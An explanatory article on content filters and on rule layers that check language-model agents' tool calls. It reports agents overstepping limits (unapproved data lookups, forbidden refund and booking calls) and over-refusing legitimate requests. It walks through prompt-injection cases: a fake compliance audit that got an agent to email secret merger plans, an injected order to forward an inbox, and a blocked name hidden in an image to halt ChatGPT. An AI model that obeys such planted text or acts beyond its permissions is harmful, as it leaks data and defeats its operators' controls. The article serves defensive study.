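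File matching compares fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from files. An exact fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so for images, platforms often use fingerprints that are similar for similar pictures. They count two files as a match if the codes differ in only a few places. With 256-bit codes and a limit of 30 differences, for example, a resized copy that differs in 8 bits would match, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 128. This method can find copies of known images without judging what they show, but it can't identify new ones.

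Reddit matches images against StopNCII, a tool that lets people submit fingerprints of their own intimate pictures without uploading the pictures. The company credits the tool with an 89.6% rise in chat messages removed for non-consensual intimate media in the second half of 2025, compared with the previous six months. That figure counts removals, so it doesn't measure how many such images the system missed.

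The combination rule also uses information that isn't in the text. The ticket post would have gone online if it had come from an account several years old.

Human reviewers get the cases that the rules can't settle. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared people with several language models that also process images at finding content that advertisers would not want to appear beside. People were more accurate, especially in complicated cases. Google's Gemini models caught more of the unsuitable content than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which raised fewer false alarms. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the gap may have narrowed.

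### How word lists and classifiers compare

Moderation researchers usually report recall, another name for the catch rate, and precision, the share of a filter's interventions that were justified. The invented delivery robot had a recall of 90% and a precision of 20%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 33%.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared a word list with a language-model classifier, although not on moderation data. Both had to find paragraphs about wages or labour in a central bank's notes from its talks with firms, and the researchers scored them against the majority view of human annotators. The word list had the higher F1 score. The model was more precise but missed more relevant paragraphs. Even a single human annotator missed 9% of the paragraphs that the majority had marked.

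Word lists are well suited to finding discussions of wages, since people tend to use the word "wages" and have no reason to disguise the topic. Lists work less well when the vocabulary varies. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of 795 keywords used to estimate how much of a training dataset concerned cybersecurity. The team had to drop 17 keywords that produced too many false matches, and the list missed texts in other languages because it was in English.

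Filters can miss most hate speech. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, by sending it messages that people had already labelled. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful ones. It caught only 19% of the messages that every annotator of one dataset had called hateful, so borderline cases don't explain the result. Open-source classifiers trained on similar data did better, as did general language models given no examples. AutoMod is partly learned, so this is evidence against one product rather than against word lists in general.

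Classifiers can also miss most of what they are meant to catch when false alarms must be rare. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested several on questions and answers about finance, medicine and law, allowing each to wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless items.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 37.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.5% | 48.1% |
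| Aegis-Guard-D | 43.5% | 34.0% |

Meta's moderation model did not improve consistently across three successive versions. On medical prompts, recall fell from 45.0% for the first version to 21.4% for the third.

Even with a 1% false alarm rate, most of a filter's flags can be wrong when harmful prompts are rare. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, Llama Guard 3 would catch 355 of them at that rate and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so only about one flag in thirty would be right. A filter like this can select text for a reviewer or a slower model to check, but blocking everything it flags would annoy many users.

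A learned classifier can also behave much like a word list. *Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026) examined how models treat slurs that members of the targeted group use about themselves. For two of the three slurs studied, Llama Guard 3 flagged text at high rates even when the use was reclaimed. Some of the disagreement between models and human annotators arises because their tasks differed. The annotators judged whether a use was reclaimed or derogatory, while OpenAI's moderation model, for example, scores text for harassment and hate.

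### AutoModerator and the volunteers who write its rules

Volunteers moderate more than 100,000 active communities on Reddit. AutoModerator applies rules that each community's moderators write. A rule can check a post's title or text and facts about its writer, such as karma, the points users earn when others vote for their posts. It can then remove the post or flag it for a moderator.

Reddit's moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments between July and December 2025. Reddit attributes 68.6% of those removals, or about 56 million, to automated systems such as AutoModerator, which volunteers program, and moderators' apps. Many removals had nothing to do with safety, since the total includes posts that were off topic or in the wrong format.

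For the main early study of Reddit's AutoModerator, *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. According to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, earlier research shows that AutoModerator reduces moderators' workload and emotional strain but is often too brittle to handle nuance. MIT Technology Review (2019) wrote that people still have to correct its mistakes.

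*The Effects of Machine-Powered Content Moderation* (2022) found that volunteer moderators in 156 communities did 20.2% more corrective work and 14.9% more supportive work with members after handing some moderation to machines.

Volunteer moderators also have a practical reason to like explicit rules. According to *ModSandbox* (2023), rule-based tools give moderators full control and let them explain what went wrong when the tool makes a mistake. For example, if a ban on "gift card" removes a question about a birthday, a moderator can identify the rule responsible and change it.

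*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where moderators disagree with one another and found that almost half involved automated decisions. Automated systems also make most of the removals on Reddit, so this figure alone doesn't show that their decisions are disputed unusually often. Replacing hand-written rules with a language model may not help much. Six models struggled with the disputed cases too, although they were given the community's name, description and rules along with the comment. The paper's analysis suggests that these cases are inherently harder.

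#### Applying the rule before the post exists

AutoModerator acts after someone submits a post, while Reddit's Post Guidance checks the draft. Post Guidance uses patterns and keywords that moderators choose, and can display a message or prevent submission. In an experiment, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned the feature to some of the 97,616 users who started a post in one of 33 communities over 63 days.

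Users with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number of posts still online after 72 hours was 5.8% higher. A submitted post was therefore about a fifth more likely to stay online that long. AutoModerator removals fell by 34.9% and user reports by 9.4%, while removals by human moderators did not change significantly. Posts from this group also received 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes, which suggests that their quality improved in more than formatting.

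A simple pattern can therefore do more good if a message alerts the user in time to fix the post. The experiment probably overstates the benefit to an average community, because the 33 communities had volunteered and the benefits were largest where moderators wrote many rules or had relied heavily on AutoModerator. It also measured community acceptance rather than harm. A scammer can use the same message to learn which words to avoid.

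### Filters and scripts around a language model

A filter on a chatbot's input can refuse a message before the model uses any computing time. A filter on the output can check the reply itself, but if the reply appears word by word, the user may see part of it before the filter blocks it.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage pipeline for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers first flag text that might concern the subject, and a slower reasoning model then compares that text with a detailed list of categories. The first stage can tolerate false alarms because the second can correct them, but nothing later in the pipeline would catch a harmful message that the first stage missed.

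NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, whose input and output rails can mask or block text, also has a small language that lets developers script parts of a conversation. Suppose a bank doesn't want its chatbot to give investment advice. The developer writes a few example questions, such as "Which shares should I buy?", and gives them a label. She then writes a flow, a rule that whenever a user's message has this label, the bot must reply with a fixed sentence referring the customer to an adviser.

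When a customer asks "Is gold a good place for my savings?", the software doesn't need a word list containing "gold". It finds the example questions closest in meaning and, in the standard setup, uses a language model to choose the label that fits. If the model chooses the right label, the software always replies with the fixed sentence. If the model labels the question as one about savings accounts, the flow never starts. The reply passes the pencil-and-paper test for a hand-written rule, but the condition that triggers it does not.

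### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, then delete it and display an error message. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) compared the behaviour to an old-fashioned if-then rule. Whenever the name appeared, ChatGPT stopped. The AI Incident Database's *Names Linked to Defamation Lawsuits Reportedly Spur Filtering Errors* lists five other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor.

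Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the filter to Hood. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called the explanation speculation, and OpenAI did not confirm why the names were on the list. It said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It fixed that block, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that others remained.

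The rule did not depend on context. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have got help sorting a class list. But a question about "David de Rothschild", whose full name includes "David Mayer", worked normally. The same names caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT product rather than something the model had learned.

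Other people could exploit the rule. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped, with no obvious way for the user to tell why. Ars Technica suggested that a website could put a blocked name in its text to keep ChatGPT from reading the page.

A narrower rule would not have been easy to write. A filter that stopped a reply only if "Brian Hood" and "bribery" appeared in the same sentence would have allowed a class list, but it would also have blocked the true statement that Hood exposed the bribery. To block only false statements, a filter has to determine what a sentence claims about him, which a list of words can't do. Blocking the name altogether is crude, but it reliably prevents false sentences that contain it, and a company facing a legal deadline may value that more than the convenience of everyone who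 shares the name.

Name matching had already caused problems for a historian named David Mayer, who died in 2023. The Wall Street Journal reports that official agencies had confused him with a Chechen terrorist because the terrorist used his name as an alias.

### China's keyword libraries

China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week. This version has been in force since 1 November 2025.

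The library should cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting subversion, pornography and false information. Each of these needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so a provider may distribute the remaining 7,500 as it likes.

These figures are less binding than they look, because they appear in an appendix marked "for reference", which describes how to prepare for a safety assessment. The main text requires providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type, but sets no size for the keyword list. An earlier Chinese text, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, included the keyword library as a numbered section of its main part. But the standard is meant to support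 registration and testing, so a provider that ignored the appendix might still have trouble with an assessor.

The rules on keywords are firmer for models that run on a phone or another device. The main text requires such products to check generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and to update the lists regularly when the device is online. A word list suits these devices because it takes little memory and works without a connection.

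The standard also limits how much a keyword filter can refuse. A service must decline questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to obtain illegal content, but must answer all others. The appendix calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, ethnicity, history and heroic martyrs. A filter that rejected every question containing a politically sensitive word would do badly on them. The appendix calls for classifiers but no keywords for the remaining 14 of the standard's 31 kinds of risk. These include defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets, which a keyword filter can miss because a secret can consist entirely of ordinary words.

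### Classifiers that read a written policy

A conventional classifier learns a policy only from examples. People label thousands of them according to the policy, and the model learns what the examples with each label have in common. If the policy changes, people have to label new examples and train the model again. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the policy along with each message and judges whether the message violates it.

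OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. For example, a video game forum could give them a policy on discussing cheats and revise its wording the same afternoon. OpenAI recommends the approach for new kinds of harm, subjects that need nuance, and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier.

Reddit is moving the same way. In August 2026 it announced that Rules Hub and other tools would eventually take over enforcement from AutoModerator. Moderators write their rules in ordinary language, and a language model judges whether a post violates a rule's intent. According to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), this would reduce the work of writing patterns and maintaining keyword lists. Moderators can still choose whether a violating post is removed, filtered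 or sent to the review queue, Social Media Today reports.

Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities but says it isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). One moderator complained that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules and called Automod "load bearing", Scott reports in *Reddit mods*. Scott also describes a dispute over account age and karma rules. Reddit wants these rules to matter less because they keep out genuine newcomers, but they also stop people who open a new account to get round a ban.

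The models' results in OpenAI's own tests are good but not outstanding. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 score of 82.9% for both models on a moderation dataset from 2022. In a harder test, a model had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking (a much bigger general model) and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal version. These figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that is right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

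Policy-reading models also need more computing power to run. In some product launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning. The company says a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate. A platform with a stable policy and plenty of labelled data may therefore have little reason to switch.

The new model is easier to audit than a conventional classifier, because anyone with access can read the policy and the model's reasoning, but it is harder to audit than a word list. A moderator who deletes a word from a list knows exactly which posts will now get through. If she changes a sentence in a written policy, she has to run the model on old posts to find out, which Rules Hub lets moderators do before they switch a rule on. OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content,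 including language that doesn't reflect the policy, so it is an imperfect substitute for a readable rule.

Only people who can see a word list can audit it. ChatGPT's users had to discover by trial and error which names it blocked.

Fixed patterns still make sense for required formats, known files, account thresholds and strings that must never appear. In OpenAI's report, testers told several models never to output a certain phrase, then tried to trick them into it. The general-purpose gpt-oss-120b followed the instruction in 91.2% of attempts. The larger safeguard model, which OpenAI doesn't intend for chat, followed it in 80.7%. A one-line check on the output would have blocked the exact phrase every time, even when it was harmless.

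## Rules on the actions of language-model agents

Language-model agents issue tool calls as well as text. Hand-written rules can test these calls directly because they have a fixed form, but the rules are bad at working out what text means, which a filter on a chatbot's text has to do. To send an email, an agent's model might write `send_email(to="alice@example.com", body="Hello")`. The model can't send the email itself, so an ordinary program reads the call and runs the email tool. Engineers can put a rule layer between the model and this program to block the email by refusing the call.

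*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for applying rules to an agent's tool calls. An agent can affect the outside world only through its tools, and a tool call consists of a name and a few typed values, so checking it against a rule gives the same result every time. Rules on tool calls don't prevent harm caused by the text of a reply alone.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

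The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to add it to the prompt, for example "never send confidential files outside the company". The model usually follows the rule, but nothing prevents it from making a forbidden tool call. It also processes emails, documents and web pages in the same stream of text as the rule, so an attacker can plant a competing instruction in one of them, which is called indirect prompt injection.

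Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested an agent whose prompt told it not to leak data. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contained a demand, disguised as a compliance audit, to send top-secret merger plans to an external address. The agent sent the plans in all five trials. With rules on its tools, it never sent them, and it still emailed a harmless report whenever asked. Stronger models resist such attacks better. In Shi and colleagues' tests without defences, 39.9% of injections succeeded against GPT-4o and 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.

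Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Palumbo and colleagues ran a drug-safety system 15 times, and its agents looked up official drug-label data 40 times without the required approval. A rule layer reduced the unapproved lookups to zero, and the system reached the correct conclusion in every run, with or without the layer.

Better models still do not follow written policies reliably. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that putting the policy in the prompt sharply reduces violations but leaves substantial errors. Some of these errors are needless refusals, such as when Claude Sonnet 5 refused about 9% of legitimate requests with the policy in its prompt.

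### A refund request, rule by rule

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's rules into three kinds. A permit defines a class of calls that the agent may make, a requirement is a condition that must also hold, and a prohibition blocks a call whatever else is true. The layer that checks these rules allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every test ran without an error.

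Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent to refund a pair of headphones, and the agent proposes `return_item(order=4417, item="headphones", refund_to="gift card")`. The rules below are invented, but most resemble those in LeanGuard's retail policy.

| Rule | Kind | Where the layer looks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the returns tool | Permit | The call | Holds |
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Requirement | Shop database | Holds |
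| The agent has looked up this order's status | Requirement | Log of earlier calls | Holds |
| The order has arrived | Requirement | Shop database | Holds |
| The refund goes to the original payment method | Requirement | Shop database | Fails, as she paid by card |
| The customer has confirmed this exact return | Requirement | Record of confirmations | Fails, as there is none |
| No refunds on clearance items | Prohibition | Product catalogue | Does not apply |

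The layer denies the call and can return the two failed requirements to the agent. The agent changes the payment method and shows the customer the details. Once she confirms, the agent submits the call again and the layer allows it.

None of these facts come from the model's own account of events. If an attacker hides the sentence "the customer has already approved this" in a product review, the record of confirmations stays empty. In LeanGuard, each confirmation covers one exact proposal and works only once, so consent to an £80 refund can't authorise an £800 one. The software records each approved call before the tool runs, so if the connection then drops and nobody knows whether the refund went through, the agent can't simply try again and risk paying twice.

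Fail-closed evaluation matters when a fact is missing, for example when the database times out and returns no delivery status. If the fourth rule were written as "the status is not *pending*", a blank status might pass, and the timeout would release the money. LeanGuard treats a missing value as an error, separate from true and false, and denies the call.

### AgentSpec's triggers, checks and responses

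*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is that the agent is about to transfer money, the check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make the model re-examine its plan. The last option is weaker than the others because it leaves the decision to a learned model. AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule matches, whereas LeanGuard refuses any call that no permit covers.

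To test AgentSpec on code, the team gave an agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent ran code in 422 cases, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% excludes two categories where the agent's code turned out not to contain the relevant flaw. AgentSpec did worst on code that can leak secrets through side channels such as timing, flagging 3 of 25 programs. The team inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one intervention in six was a false alarm.

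With AgentSpec on, a simulated household robot carried out none of its hazardous tasks, compared with up to 79% without it, depending on the category. A single rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 hazardous scenarios. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios built around traffic violations, a car using AgentSpec obeyed the law in every run.

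These results are less impressive than they look because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. They took the driving rules from the earlier work that supplied the scenarios. The tests therefore show that AgentSpec can express the necessary rules, but not how many dangers a rule-writer would anticipate.

A separate experiment comes closer to measuring that. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the code and robot cases, and the team tested them on the rest. The rules caught 87.3% of the risky code. For the robot, the paper reports 95.6% as both the share of risky cases stopped and the precision, but it reports recall as 71.0%. Recall is the share of risky cases stopped, so the true share could be either 95.6% or 71.0%. For the car, o1 saw no example scenarios, and its rules prevented five of the eight violations.

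Some of o1's rules were too narrow and others too broad. One protected only the system files named in its examples, and the car's speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Another rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Current models would probably write better rules than o1, but a vague requirement such as "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" still wouldn't specify which cases the rule should cover.

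### LeanGuard's rules about the past

One of the refund rules required the agent to look up the order first. An agent that skips this step may still issue a correct refund if the order happens to qualify, but it could also refund a later order that doesn't. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual tests overlook the skipped step when the refund is correct, because they compare only the final state of the database with the correct one.

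LeanGuard can express rules about the past with three operators:

- *Previous* tests the most recent relevant event.
- *Once* tests whether something has happened at any earlier point, such as the agent reading the order's status.
- *Since* tests whether a condition has held continuously from some event onwards, such as the customer staying logged in after confirming.

The rule's writer can limit each operator to a period of time, or to events that concern one customer or order. Without a limit to one order, looking up order 4416 would satisfy a requirement to look up order 4417.

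The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for any policy and any history of events, the program allows a call exactly when the formal definition of the rules does. This excludes bugs such as code that applies a time limit to the wrong event. Lean checks the proof when the policy is built, so the checking adds no work to individual calls.

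The proof doesn't establish that the rules match what the company wants. A language model drafted the 45 rules, which cover three kinds of customer service, and people reviewed and corrected them. The guarantee also holds only if the databases are accurate and every call goes through the checker. In the experiments, a separate model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

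#### Forbidden calls and flagged conversations

The team tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers while following a written company policy. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. The agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids without the guard, and none with it. The true number without the guard may be higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented.

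That result follows from the design, since LeanGuard runs only the calls its policy allows. As a more independent measure, a language model judged whether each conversation broke the company's written policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 6.5% when LeanGuard gave the agent feedback on denied calls.

The drop was smaller for several reasons. Of the 97 calls that the judge still flagged, 34 involved behaviour that the Lean policy has no rule for, such as handing a customer to a human agent too soon. In 22 cases the guard had used facts that the judge couldn't see, for example that a customer asking for roaming was abroad. Another 38 were disagreements about consent, some of them caused by the faulty confirmation screen. The 6.5% therefore includes both gaps in the rules and errors by the judge.

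Overall task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% with feedback, a difference that could be chance. Success on retail tasks fell by 7.9 percentage points. One possible cause is a rule that allowed only one modification per order, which was stricter than the company's policy and stopped 158 calls.

#### Attacks under a read-only policy

The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in several industries. Here LeanGuard let agents read public data and the customer's own records but not change anything. Benign success in the table is the share of ordinary tasks completed. In a direct attack, the malicious instruction comes in the user's message.

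| | Benign success, no guard | Benign success, with guard | Direct attacks succeeding, no guard | Direct attacks succeeding, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |

Telecom agents completed as many ordinary tasks as before because those tasks rarely require changing a record. An agent can look up a bill with read access alone, and restricting it to read access stops most attacks. Booking a flight or trading a share requires a change, so travel and finance agents could no longer complete any tasks. The zeros for attacks in those two rows are weak evidence of the rules' quality, since the agents couldn't make any bookings or trades, including fraudulent ones.

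Medical tasks account for much of the overall loss in benign success. LeanGuard blocked the agent from registering patients, and most later steps then failed because the patient didn't exist. When medical tasks are excluded, benign success fell from 60.2% without the guard to 24.3% with it. These percentages also exclude runs that the benchmark could not score (1,832 with the guard and 1,336 without it).

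#### What agents did after a denial

In the customer-service tests, agents repeated the same call after 30% of denials that gave no reason and after 22% of denials that named the failed rule and offered a hint. This feedback also raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, from 5.5% to 9.1%. The share remained small partly because many of the denied actions should never have gone ahead.

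After being denied a call, agents solved about three-quarters of the tasks in which they recovered and about a third of those in which they did not. Feedback hardly changed either rate, so it helped by making recoveries more common.

Sankar and colleagues also tried having Lean correct the calls. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to a wrong value in the call, such as refunding to the wrong card. Lean's software found an alternative for 88 of these and proved that the policy allowed it, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases it switched the refund to the original payment method. The team ran this search on recordings of the tests, so the agents never received the corrections.

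### Progent's permissions for each task

Progent gives the agent a new set of permissions for each request, whereas a fixed policy has to be broad enough for every task the agent might receive. Its rules allow or forbid a tool depending on the values in the call, for example allowing chat messages only to one named person. Prohibitions take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule mentions.

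People can write Progent's rules, but in the main experiments a language model wrote most of them, because nobody could draft a policy by hand for every request. Progent is therefore partly learned, like RoboGuard, although ordinary software enforces the rules.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the permission to messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which might mislead the model into proposing that the agent be allowed to send email.

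A solver, software that decides logical questions, checks whether each proposal would allow any call that the current rules don't. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, so an attacker can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed. But the solver can't distinguish the three tools that the task needs from the one that the attacker wants. Both requests came from emails and both widen the permissions, so the approver has to tell them apart.

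Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions, without lowering the share of tasks completed. The permissions written at the start reduced the rate to 2.5% on their own. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all of these attacks.

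*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cautions that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people can fail to write. Progent also assumes that the user is honest, which suits a personal assistant better than a customer-service agent. When Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on τ²-bench, with Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model writing the permissions, the share of tasks with a forbidden call rose from 2.0% to 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and task success fell from 72.7% to 66.9%. The comparison favours LeanGuard because it counts violations of LeanGuard's own policy.

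### Tracking where information came from

An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential file, read a supplier's document and email a customer. Together, these actions are risky because the supplier's document might contain an instruction to email the file. Rules that check each call separately can't detect this combination. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, which keeps a graph of which messages and tool results may have influenced each later step.

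Its policies are written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that originated in database research. The central rule in their example is:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Two more rules define "tainted". Untrusted input is tainted, and so is anything that depends on a tainted event. The second rule applies repeatedly, so the label can spread from a supplier's document to the agent's notes, then to its draft and finally to the email. Secrecy spreads in the same way. Software can also use a language model to translate a policy from ordinary English into Datalog, but with no guarantee that the translation is right.

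FORGE can't inspect the model to determine which text influenced an answer, so it treats each answer as depending on everything in the conversation so far. If the agent read the supplier's document before writing an email, the email is tainted even if it uses nothing from the document. This assumption is safe but leads to false interventions.

FORGE did best on customer service. Palumbo and colleagues ran τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which had the company's policy in their prompts. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. The airline gain came entirely from the 33 of 150 task-model pairs in which FORGE blocked something, where success rose by 31 percentage points.

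*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a similar gain with a few short Python checks and explained how blocking an agent's action can help the agent complete its task. If an agent wrongly cancels a booking, the booking may be impossible to restore, and the task then fails whatever the agent does next. If a rule blocks the cancellation, the agent can still find the right solution. Benchmarks like τ²-bench also compare the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden change usually causes the task to be marked as failed.

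### Guard code from company policies

Turning a company's written policies into rules by hand is slow. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) automated this step at IBM. Their system, ToolGuard, reads the policy documents in advance and produces guard code for each tool. For example, it might turn the sentence "basic economy tickets cannot be changed" into a function that looks up the ticket's class whenever the agent tries to change a flight. The agent's call goes ahead only if the function accepts it. No model takes part in that decision, and a developer can read the code beforehand.

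Zwerdling and colleagues call their results on simulated airline tasks encouraging but preliminary. But the method is already used in a product. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that uses ToolGuard to generate guard code from plain-language policies and stores the code for later runs.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) objects that ToolGuard's functions don't receive the conversation, so they can't check whether the customer agreed to a change. It instead has a language model read the dialogue before each call. This covers more of the policy, but the verdict is no longer deterministic, and simulated conversations took 74% longer on average when *NOMOS* (2026) tested a reimplementation. NOMOS compiles policies into data instead of code, so software can check the compiled rules against the tools' definitions without a test suite or a language model. LeanGuard avoids reading the dialogue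 by requiring a separate record of consent, but something still has to create that record.

A guard that only blocks tool calls can't make an agent do what the policy requires. If the agent should offer a stranded passenger compensation and never does, the guard has no call to check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) turns the policy into a graph of steps, tracks each request through it and gives the agent the next step. On average, this raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all four attempts by 20 percentage points.

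### "Rule-based" guardrails that a model runs

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, also found that strong models often fail by leaving out a necessary tool call. These omissions made up 52% to 57% of the failures of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. The benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and finance. The team added three checks before each tool call, which test whether the values in the call are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needed, and whether the call is irrelevant or redundant.

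The paper calls these guardrails rule-based, but all three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they fail the pencil-and-paper test and are learned checkers. The model even does the check for valid values, though ordinary code could do much of it.

With the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them. The checks wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 it had passed. Across six models, the checks raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, while safety instructions in the prompt changed them by between −0.3 and +5.5. The gains may be overstated, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and judged the results. A checker that applies the same standard as the judge for a correct call has an advantage it would not have in real use.

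### Narrow permissions and useful work

Palumbo and colleagues compared several levels of strictness on AgentDojo with the same GPT-4o agent. For all four results in the table, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence against prompt injections.

| Restriction on tool calls | Attacks succeeding | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
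| Only tools that a model selected for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, with rules on where each value came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, with no consequential calls after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Each restriction prevented more useful work than the one before. The last step was a particularly bad tradeoff, since it lowered the task completion rate by 29 percentage points, while the change in attacks was no larger than the variation between runs. The strictest policy stops an agent from acting once it has read an email from a stranger, and much office work involves reading such emails and acting on them.

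The less strict FORGE policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. It still fails on some reasonable requests. If a user says "pay the attached bill", the account number has to come from the bill, and a rule about sources can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

The trade-off is much weaker when rules forbid only actions that nobody should want. For example, FORGE's airline rules blocked mistakes, so agents completed more tasks. The trade-off is strongest when an attack and a legitimate task need the same permission, as with payments, bookings and trades.

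Progent kept almost all of the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo by fitting the permissions to each request, but this relies on a model to write the permissions and on someone to approve each expansion of them. In the main tests, the software approved every expansion, to represent a careless user, and 1.0% of attacks succeeded. Refusing every expansion was the safest automatic setting, but agents then could not use tools they turned out to need partway through a task. When people reviewed the initial permissions and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the permission changes were expansions, so the reviewers had little to do after the start. An agent that trades shares or books flights all day would need its most important permission for almost every task, so a person who approved each use would be supervising most of its work.

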